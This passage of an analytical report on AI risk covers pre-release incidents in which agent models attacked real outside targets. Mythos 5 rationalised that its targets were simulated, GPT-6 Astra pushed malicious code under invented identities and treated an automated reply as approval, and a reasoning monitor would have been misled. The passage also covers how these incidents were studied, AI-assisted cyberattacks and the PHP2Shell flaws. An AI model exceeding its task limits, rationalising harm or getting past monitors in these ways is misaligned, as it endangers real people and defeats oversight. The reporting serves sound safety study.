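In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, so it seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake. Anthropic has since withdrawn that explanation and says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about a model's beliefs from the model's own statements.

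The company changed its mind partly because of "resampling" experiments, in which researchers restart the model from a chosen point in the transcript, change the evidence it sees and check whether it acts differently. Clearer evidence that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it attacked about as often. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

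Researchers also showed the same evidence, piece by piece, to copies of Mythos 5 that had not taken part in the exercise. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that it had kept pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

UK AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident in October. The question was about alignment, which UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations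 where, if the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

The people in these recreations were simulated, and Mythos 5 correctly concluded that they were, though for poor reasons. A model that correctly recognises a simulation may behave better in the real world, so the recreations may overstate the risk. The July transcripts avoid this problem because the targets were real, but there are only a few transcripts.

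Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model has said that it is in a simulation. This seems right because Mythos 5 attacked real people while saying they were simulated. The same statement in a test therefore gives little reassurance that a model would not harm real people.

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The internal research model stopped on its own, but it carried on in most reruns, so the first result may have been luck.

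Anthropic's newer models appear to behave better. In the company's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised that they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic has some evidence that training was the reason, since adding more alignment exercises to it reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Anthropic found no single root cause of the original problem.

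A model's bad reasoning can also mislead the systems meant to catch it. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour, and the safeguards on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main attacks.

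### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested whether it would behave the same way. For safety, the institute used other AI models to simulate the whole exercise, including everything the agent could reach. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and the agent's only instruction was to complete a cybersecurity evaluation.

The rates below are from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*.

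| Model | Runs with a full supply-chain attack on an outside project |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | None, in a smaller set of tests |

In a typical run, Astra wrote malicious code for an outside project and submitted it under invented identities. It sometimes argued with reviewers who had spotted the danger.

Part of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than greater willingness. A weaker model might start such an attack just as often but fail to finish it, which would lower its rate of full attacks.

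Clearer instructions made full attacks much less common. In the 10 scenarios most likely to lead to an attack, UK AISI told the model more plainly that anything not listed was not allowed. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). With so few runs, the true rate under the clearer instructions could be from about 2% to 20%, so an operator could not rely on instructions alone.

Astra often requested permission before attacking. The only reply was an automated instruction to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that no human had written it. A human supervisor might have refused. The results therefore apply best to agents that work unattended, which is how many companies want to use them.

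According to Constantin, UK AISI's main caveat was that Astra may have recognised the simulation and acted differently as a result. Recognising it could have made an attack seem harmless to the model, or led the model to behave well because it was being watched. If Astra recognises simulations more often than its predecessors, the comparison between models is also weaker. The 29.2% rate comes from simulated hacking exercises without safeguards and is not an estimate for office work.

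Astra did better in OpenAI's own tests, where it was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be correct, because UK AISI measured one serious kind of violation, while OpenAI summarised all its alignment tests. A model may commit that kind of violation more often than its predecessor even if it commits fewer violations overall.

### What 2026 turned from conjecture into observation

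"Loss of control" covers several different claims, and the evidence for some of them changed much more than for others.

| Claim | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents sometimes attack outsiders without instructions to do so | Observed at UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Agents sometimes try to deceive real people to finish a task | Observed at UK AISI |
| These actions can damage real systems or data | Observed in Anthropic's incidents |
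| Agents do this in ordinary use | Not shown |
| Agents pursue aims of their own beyond the task | Not shown, and Anthropic found no sign of it in its incidents |
| Agents copy themselves and stay beyond human control | Not shown, with partial success on simplified tasks in 2025 |

One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen, so the first three claims are no longer speculative. How often it happens is still unknown. The known cases from UK AISI and Anthropic all involved agents that had been told to hack something and were running with safeguards off. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and in August UK AISI saw no clear indication of it outside testing.

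The incidents provide only indirect evidence about lasting escape. The agents were trying to finish an exercise, and nothing suggests that they were trying to avoid being shut down. But some of what they did, such as obtaining accounts and credentials and leaving resources for other agents, would also help an agent escape. It is still fair to call lasting escape speculative, but the incidents show that models can do harm without a person telling them to.

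### Testing becomes a source of risk

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after one of its tests for dangerous capabilities put real people at risk. It then made three changes with support from the NCSC, as UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. It resumed most testing at the end of September, about two months after the incident.

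The first change was tighter control of internet access, which staff now have to justify each time. The institute had judged the risk of open access acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

The second was monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. In July, the unsanctioned behaviour began on the 25th, but general security monitoring did not detect it until the 28th.

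Finally, UK AISI changed how it designs tests. Staff now assume a capable model may go beyond its task, and they limit in advance what it can reach. The institute also promised extra checks that each task can be solved as intended, and an audit of past evaluations for similar behaviour.

In August, OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever it worked as an agent, including in training. The company slowed its testing and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

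By December UK AISI was again publishing results for models with their cyber safeguards off. Restricting internet access can make such tests less realistic. That loss of realism is acceptable for now, because an institute can disclose it when reporting a score, while a model with open access could attack someone outside the test and cause harm that the institute can't undo.

Timing is a harder problem because government testing mostly aims to inform decisions about a model's release, but all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that the company runs before release. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that risks now emerge during development. The institute proposes to work with companies on better practices but does not seek to impose requirements.

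Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an outside investigator, examine its incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from before and after the incidents. UK AISI also plans to have METR review its own incident, and in August the two were still deciding what the review would cover.

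## Finding out what harm has already happened

Tests measure what a model can do, but a government also needs to know what damage AI has already helped to cause. The evidence comes from AI companies, government agencies, police, security firms and journalists, who each know only part of the problem. It is strongest for fraud, sexual imagery and routine cybercrime. Even there, establishing that a criminal used a model is usually easier than working out what difference the model made.

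In 2025, CAISI studied the monitoring of deployed AI systems by reviewing 87 papers and holding three workshops with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitoring after release could fill the gaps left by controlled tests, but that the field has few proven methods and no common terminology. The report collects practitioners' views and does not measure harm.

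### What AI companies know about attackers

When someone misuses a closed model, the most direct source of evidence is the developer's record of what the person asked for and what the model supplied.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies their activity using ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods run by the US non-profit MITRE.

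| What the account holders used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware (malicious software) | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used Claude to prepare an attack, and few used it to find their way around a network they had already entered. The few who did had higher risk scores on average.

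Guru and colleagues calculate the risk score by adding points for the attacker, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. These percentages don't measure how often harm was observed, because someone who builds working malware can score highly without any known victim.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but it could explain all of it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,200 attackers use Claude in each half-year and 400 of them are medium risk or above. If Anthropic catches 10% of each group, it finds 40 riskier attackers and 80 others, so a third of those it catches are riskier. If it then learns to catch 25% of the riskier group and still catches 10% of the others, it finds 100 riskier attackers and 80 others.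 The riskier share rises to 56%, although the attackers have not changed.

Guru and colleagues point to an increase in requests for help inside networks that attackers had already entered as evidence of a real change. But better detection of dangerous accounts would also turn up more of these requests. Guru and colleagues also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a sample of accounts chosen for their detailed records cannot establish that.

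The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that sophisticated attackers may avoid this monitoring by using open-weight models or other companies' models, so Anthropic's data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, says its cases are the most notable and novel ones and "aren't typical misuse". In one of them, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

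Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, and judges this by the speed, scale and depth of the attack. Unlike the laboratory trials described earlier, these cases have no comparison group. The theft was fast, at 34 hours, but the case doesn't show how long the same criminals would have taken without AI.

Anthropic has a stake in how readers understand such cases because it sells AI for cyber defence and wants to look vigilant, but it also has reason to play down harm done with its own product. Some of its evidence concerns competitors, as the September report also accuses seven labs based in China of harvesting Claude's answers to train their own models, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

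### Agencies, security firms, databases and statistics

National cyber agencies receive reports from victims, companies and intelligence services. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of software flaws that attackers have exploited. An entry is good evidence that somebody has used the flaw, but it does not show how many victims there were or whether the attackers used AI. Agencies want organisations to install updates quickly, which gives them a reason to stress the danger, and they often have to keep their best evidence secret. Police depend on victims to report crimes, and victims rarely know what software the criminal used.

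Security companies monitor their customers' networks and run honeypots, which are decoy servers that attract attacks. They can count attempted attacks within hours, but most attempts fail, and attacks on decoys do no real damage. The companies also sell protection, so they benefit when people are alarmed.

Incident databases collect individual cases, often from press reports. Rao and colleagues note that each database uses its own criteria, that "AI incident" has no clear definition, and that there is no central body to report to. One workshop participant said incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. If recorded incidents double, the cause may be more harm or more interest from journalists. Common harms may also be missing because journalists no longer report them.

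Fraud statistics cover many more victims and measure their losses, but they rarely show what part AI played. UK victims lose £106 million a year to romance scams, for instance, but that figure includes scams that didn't use AI. Someone who trusted a cloned voice may never find out it was fake. Banks that have to repay some victims also have an interest in how they classify a loss.

Surveys of how people use AI can give early warning of where harm might appear. UK AISI's *How are AI Agents used?*, a joint project with the Bank of England, examined 177,436 tools that developers published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools all use MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to other software such as calendars, web browsers and payment systems.

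Over 16 months, the share of downloads going to tools that take action, rather than read or analyse information, rose from 24% to 65%. The number of MCP servers (packages of tools) that could make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Many of these handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse.

None of these figures measures harm. A developer may download a tool and never use it, or download it many times. Also, 90% of downloads were for software development and other IT work. But a regulator can use the survey to decide where to look for harm. If agents start sending money to the wrong people, the banks and cryptocurrency exchanges that process the payments will probably notice before any AI institute does.

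### Five questions about a reported case

An assessor can compare cases from these different sources by asking the same questions about each one.

1. **Did harm occur?** A failed attempt, or a successful attack on a decoy, is a warning but has no victim.
2. **Did anyone use a model?** The best evidence is the developer's record of the conversation or AI software on the attacker's computer. Good grammar in a phishing email is not enough.
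3. **What did the model add?** It might have made the attack faster, cheaper or more convincing, or made it possible for somebody who lacked the skill.
4. **Would the harm have happened anyway?** The attacker may have had other ways to do the same thing.
5. **Who confirmed it?** Ten articles based on one company's statement are still one source.

Suppose a gang clones a man's voice and uses the clone to persuade his grandmother to send £5,000. Her bank has a record of the payment, and police find the cloning software on a gang member's laptop. The harm and the use of AI are well established, and the clone probably made the call more convincing. But if the gang had been taking similar sums for years by imitating relatives' voices themselves, she might have lost the money anyway.

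The last example is easy because all the facts are invented. In the two real cases below, at least one of the answers is missing.

### The automated espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' computer systems. The group, which Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, had built software that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Its members also told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

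According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and breached a handful of them. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* overstated this, reporting that the group had breached at least 30.

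Anthropic's records leave little doubt that the group used a model, but it is much less clear what the model added. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the "tactical work" on its own and that humans contributed 10% to 20% of the "total effort", but these percentages measure different things. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part of the system was building the software around Claude, and that people did this.

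The percentage also depends on whether work is measured by time or by decisions. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The human share was between about 1% and 14% by time, but much larger by decisions, because the attack could not go ahead without approval.

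Claude also made the attackers' work harder at times, because they had to check everything it reported. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting that it had obtained login details that did not work.

Klein thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. This is the most useful figure for judging whether the harm would have happened anyway. A government-backed group could probably have found ten hackers and attacked at least some of these targets without AI. A criminal working alone might not be able to carry out an attack at all without the same saving in labor.

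Some researchers called Anthropic's report "made up" or overstated, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) covered the dispute over the 90% figure. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the attackers used only standard techniques and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that defenders use to check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with organisations that had agreements to receive them.

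Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, made probably the most important criticism. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary hacking tools could have done as well.

Others questioned Anthropic's motives. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in the technology news site The Stack, accused the company of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open models "out of existence". LeCun is a leading advocate of open models, so he also has a stake in the argument. His accusation doesn't fit the report well, since the attackers used Anthropic's own closed model, and Anthropic volunteered that the model had been unreliable.

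Readers can mistake later references to the campaign for confirmation. MITRE now lists it in its catalogue of attacks, but the entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, cites Anthropic's report as its source. The AI Incident Database files sceptical articles by Ars Technica and BleepingComputer under the same incident, so a reader who tallies press reports could count criticism of the claim as support.

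A Russian espionage case in Anthropic's September 2026 report has better outside support. Attackers compromised companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used their access to send malware to guests. Microsoft had published its own account of the method in July, but the finding that the attackers used Claude still depends on Anthropic.

Public evidence indicates that a capable group used Claude for much of the routine work in the 2025 espionage campaign, and that a few of the group's attacks succeeded. Many headlines claimed more than this. It is still unknown how much worse AI made the campaign.

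### The PHP flaws

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used AI.

Researchers found the PHP2Shell bugs in 2024, but the bugs went unfixed because nobody knew how to exploit them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*). Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, also reports that the maintainers had known about the problem. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif built working attacks with help from AI. Nobody has shown how far the team would have got without it. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, groups PHP2Shell with other flaws that AI discovered,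 although researchers had found these bugs before AI helped the team exploit them.

Harm was just as hard to establish. Constantin (2026) reported on 22 October, in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to use the flaws, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked. Banks in Japan still went offline, so some people lost services even though no attack was known to have succeeded.

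Several security companies then reported successful attacks, but two had to retract their claims. The table is based on SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* and two articles by Greig (2026), *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* and the later *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*.

| Who reported it | Claim | Status by 29 October |
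|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Attempts from 17 October, before the flaws were public | Attempts, not break-ins |
| Sophos | A successful attack | Retracted on 22 October |
| Palo Alto Networks | A link between the flaws and an attack on a European government agency | Retracted on 25 October |
| A researcher at Perplexity | 35 successful attacks on decoy servers | Well documented, but he had set the decoys up to make success easier |
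| GreyNoise | At least six successful attacks | Amount of damage unclear |
| Dream | Break-ins at 24 firewalls | CISA declined to comment |

On the afternoon of 26 October, SC Media UK reported still no publicly known victim and no mass exploitation. CISA confirmed in an advisory that day that attackers had exploited the flaws, although the extent remained unclear (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*).

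Three days later, the security company Dream reported that an attacker had started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed it to 240 and broken into 24. The attacker concentrated on two of the 24, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream dated most of the attacks to 23 and 24 October. If it is right, the break-ins had already happened when SC Media UK reported that no victim was publicly known. SC Media UK had warned that there could be unreported victims.

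Dream found signs that the attacker had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. This is reasonable evidence that the attacker used AI, but it does not show what the AI did. Dream also cited the use of Chinese models as one reason for thinking the attacker was Chinese. On its own that would be weak evidence, because people anywhere in the world can download these models.

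It is hard to judge whether the alarm was justified. If almost everyone installs an update and few attacks follow, the danger may have been small, or the update may have prevented a disaster. In December, Irei was still asking whether this had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

The best evidence comes from servers that nobody had updated. The successful attacks on decoys show that the danger was real. But the decoys were set up in a way that unusually favoured attackers, and most of the attack code available in October worked only in ideal conditions. The security company Trail of Bits said it had an unreleased attack that worked on ordinary configurations. The flaws were therefore dangerous when skilled attackers used them, but much less useful for careless mass attacks, at least during the first week.

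AI may also have reduced the total harm in this case. The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, and a hostile group could have worked out how to exploit them and told nobody. Because Calif did so first and reported its findings, the maintainers could prepare a fix. The publicity also led attackers to look for servers without the fix, and the known break-ins are part of the resulting harm.

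### An invented case: a week of outages

Investigators may also lack evidence that an attack happened at all. Suppose a bank, an online office service and a government agency all have outages in the same week. Many people suspect AI, but investigators find no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages.

In this case the harm clearly happened, but there is no evidence that a model was used. Independent failures sometimes happen close together by chance, so several large failures in one week are not necessarily connected.

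Suppose also that the agency traces its own outage to a rushed software update meant to fix flaws that AI had found. AI would then have contributed to the outage without any attacker using it, but only through people's decisions about how fast to install updates and how much to test them first.

An assessor should record the outages as real damage with no demonstrated link to a cyberattack, and list the agency's outage separately as a possible side effect of AI-assisted security work. Putting all of the week's outages in a database of AI incidents would inflate the count. But the assessor shouldn't take the lack of evidence as proof that no link will emerge, because the organisations that investigate an outage are often the ones that would look bad if an attacker had caused it.

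### Why a steady share can hide a large increase

Rates are usually more informative than single cases, but few exist for harm from AI, and a rate can mislead. In a hypothetical case, researchers record 50,000 software flaws one year and 100,000 the next, and attackers exploit 1% of them in both years. The rate stays the same, but the number of exploited flaws doubles from 500 to 1,000.

The number of exploited flaws has doubled from 500 to 1,000, even though the share of flaws exploited has held steady at 1%. The share would have had to fall to 0.5% for the number to stay at 500.

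The workload has also doubled. Attackers exploit one in every 100 flaws, and defenders often cannot tell in advance which flaws will be exploited.

This does not mean that harm from hacking has doubled. One flaw in PHP can expose more organisations than hundreds of flaws in obscure programs, but each flaw counts equally in the total. The count also includes only known exploitation, and attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws. Attackers may have secretly used some of the other flaws for years before anyone recorded them.

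Such figures also would not show that attackers used AI, since the increase might come from defenders using it to look for flaws. Those flaws already existed, so recording and fixing more of them should make software safer in the long run, provided that users get the fixes before attackers exploit the flaws.

### The harms that institutes test least

The harms with the best public evidence are not the ones that AI institutes test for most. According to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that general-purpose AI systems are already causing real-world harm. Its examples include criminals cloning the voices of executives or relatives to obtain money, and people making sexual images of others without consent. One study estimated that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. About 15% of UK adults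 say they have seen deepfake pornography, and its targets are mostly women and girls.

These figures have limits too. The 96% is a share of videos, so it doesn't show how many victims there are, and people who have seen such images are not necessarily the people harmed by them. But it is clear that people use AI for these purposes and that others suffer as a result. For biological weapons, by contrast, there is little public evidence of attempts, and secrecy rules and weapons treaties may restrict researchers who study the subject.

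UK AISI's list of updates gives a rough idea of its priorities. Between February and October 2026, at least seven posts reported measurements of models' hacking ability. One post covered fraud, and another announced a partnership on the security of AI voices. The institute's last post about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse was in December 2025. NIST's list of CAISI's work includes several assessments of Chinese models but nothing on fraud or sexual imagery. Neither list shows how much money or staff time went into each subject, and some work stays secret.

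Hacking tests also don't closely match observed use. Cyber ranges mainly test whether a model can move through a network and take it over, yet only 6.5% of the accounts in Anthropic's analysis used Claude to move between machines, while two-thirds used it to develop malware. This mismatch is easier to justify, because taking over the network can be the bottleneck, as it was in the extortion example.

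The main argument for the institutes' choice is that some harms are too severe to wait for. A government can count this year's fraud cases and adjust its policy next year, but it can't handle a pandemic that way. Institutes also have advantages in security work that few others share, including access to secret intelligence and unreleased models. Police, banks and regulators already deal with fraud and abuse.

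Testing frontier models might not prevent much of the documented harm. Many deepfake tools are free or cheap, need no technical skill and let people stay anonymous. Testing the newest chatbot would have little effect on someone using an old image generator.

The argument for giving priority to fraud and sexual abuse is that they already have known victims, while the number of people biological tests will save is a guess. Suppose, with invented figures, that a biological disaster would cost £20 billion. At a 1% chance each year, the average cost would be £200 million a year, nearly twice what British victims lose to romance scams. At 0.1%, it would be £20 million, less than a fifth of those losses. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, so the calculation doesn't show which harm should come first. It also leaves out how much of either harm a test would prevent.

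Documented harms also let researchers check whether tests predict real harm. If models with higher scores on UK AISI's fraud questions do not appear more often in real fraud cases, the questions may be measuring the wrong thing. Researchers could check a biological test this way only after a disaster.

On balance, the institutes can reasonably spend most of their testing effort on severe harms, but they should not neglect common ones. The cheapest improvement would be better records rather than more tests. If police and banks recorded whether there was evidence of AI use in each fraud case, and what kind of evidence, a government could start to measure a harm it now knows mostly from examples. UK AISI, which published a post in July 2025 on its work to track criminal misuse, would be well placed to help design those records.

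## Comparing developers' claims with outside tests and later events

Claude Mythos Preview is one of the few models whose public record covers the developer's first warning, outside tests and later events. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Later evidence supports the claim that the model was unusually good at turning software flaws into working attacks, but there is much less evidence that it was unusually good at finding them. By early December there was no good public evidence of the surge in destructive attacks that Anthropic had feared. This lack of evidence has several possible explanations, some far more reassuring than others.

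### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), stated that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, all unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic gave three examples of flaws, all of which the software's developers had already fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to that machine. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

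Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon and warned that cyberattacks could become much more frequent and destructive. It therefore gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

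A flaw harms nobody until somebody writes an exploit, an input or program that uses the flaw to do something unauthorised. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Anthropic staff were most worried that Mythos Preview could write exploits and combine them into complete attacks. In May they predicted that models at this level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months.

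### What UK AISI's tests could settle

According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos Moment*, the Bank of England, the Treasury and other British authorities held urgent discussions within days of the warning, and the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve reportedly summoned the heads of major banks.

UK AISI had early access to the model and could compare it with earlier models on the same tests. Those tests covered only some of Anthropic's claims.

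| Anthropic's claim | Result of UK AISI's tests in April |
|---|---|
| The model is a leap beyond earlier ones | Confirmed for long attacks, since it was the first to finish The Last Ones |
| It can find and exploit flaws without human help | Confirmed, but in simulated systems that the testers had made vulnerable |
| Such models could make real attacks more frequent and destructive | Qualified: it could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, and tests on defended ones were still to come |
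| It has found thousands of serious flaws in real software | Not examined |
| It surpasses all but the most skilled people | No direct comparison with people |

UK AISI's result was therefore good independent evidence for part of Anthropic's announcement, but it didn't make the rest any more likely to be true. A minister told only that the institute had "confirmed" Anthropic's claims might have thought somebody in government had checked the thousands of flaws.

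The institute had also tested a weaker version of the model than the one Anthropic gave its partners, so its first published results understated the capabilities of the partners' version.

### The sceptics and GPT-5.5

Critics compared Anthropic's announcement with OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, a model that now seems harmless. Some called the restrictions marketing, and others suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Yann LeCun called the reaction "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could get similar results.

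These objections mostly concern Anthropic's motives, and a company with a commercial reason to exaggerate may still be right about its model. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that OpenAI planned to restrict a similar model to a small group of companies. If so, a shortage of computing power at Anthropic is unlikely to fully explain why it held Mythos back.

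A more specific objection was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and was released without catastrophe. If two models are equally capable and releasing one does no visible damage, restricting the other looks unnecessary.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined this argument and the other public evidence in June. It found that some comparisons with GPT-5.5 had used the early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Other comparisons used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, so the results could show little difference between them.

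Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking tests into one index. The stronger version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Because the intervals overlap, the index alone gives only moderate evidence that Mythos Preview was better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

The newer and harder tests show larger gaps between Mythos Preview and other models. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome flaws described earlier, Mythos Preview was able to run arbitrary code on 21. No other model did so on any of the flaws with the same supporting software. One of the test's creators and another expert had privately discussed one of the methods Mythos Preview used and dismissed it as too complex. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Anthropic's previous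 best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 15.

Anthropic still helped produce much of this evidence. Epoch AI attributes a lot of the jump to four tests. Anthropic staff helped build two of them, including ExploitGym. Anthropic also ran its own models on ExploitGym and ExploitBench, although ExploitBench's creators verified the results on their test. UK AISI's cyber ranges are the only one of the four tests that an outside body both built and ran. Their results are consistent with the others, so Anthropic's involvement is unlikely to explain the jump.

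Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws, because no test of that skill was still hard enough to separate the best models. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on searching, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security company Aisle claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This weakens Anthropic's claim but doesn't refute it, because recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program.

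Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's ability was more than hype and that the model was a large advance in writing exploits. For finding flaws, the main improvements were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

### Counting the flaws

The claim about thousands of flaws is easier to check now, because Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger of individual findings. A ledger entry starts as a hash, a code computed from the finding's details. When Anthropic later reveals the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the details have not changed.

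VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has used the ledger to criticise the project. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that only 217 flaws were marked as fixed on 2 November. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

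Anthropic (2026) reported 629 patched flaws on its dashboard for the same day. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reconciles the two figures by treating the 217 as part of the 629. If that is right, about 400 of the flaws that VulnCheck counts as only reported already have a fix.

The apparent trend depends on which figure is used. The table combines the dashboard and the ledger with earlier counts from Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, and from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* by Garrity (2026), the VulnCheck researcher who follows the project.

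| 2026 | Candidate flaws | Reported to maintainers | Patched (dashboard) | Marked fixed (ledger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | Not given |
| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,300 | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

VulnCheck says maintainers fixed only 15 more flaws in the last two months, but the dashboard shows they fixed 208. Even so, the patched share of reported flaws fell from about 18% to 12%, probably because Anthropic more than doubled the number of reports and maintainers could not keep up.

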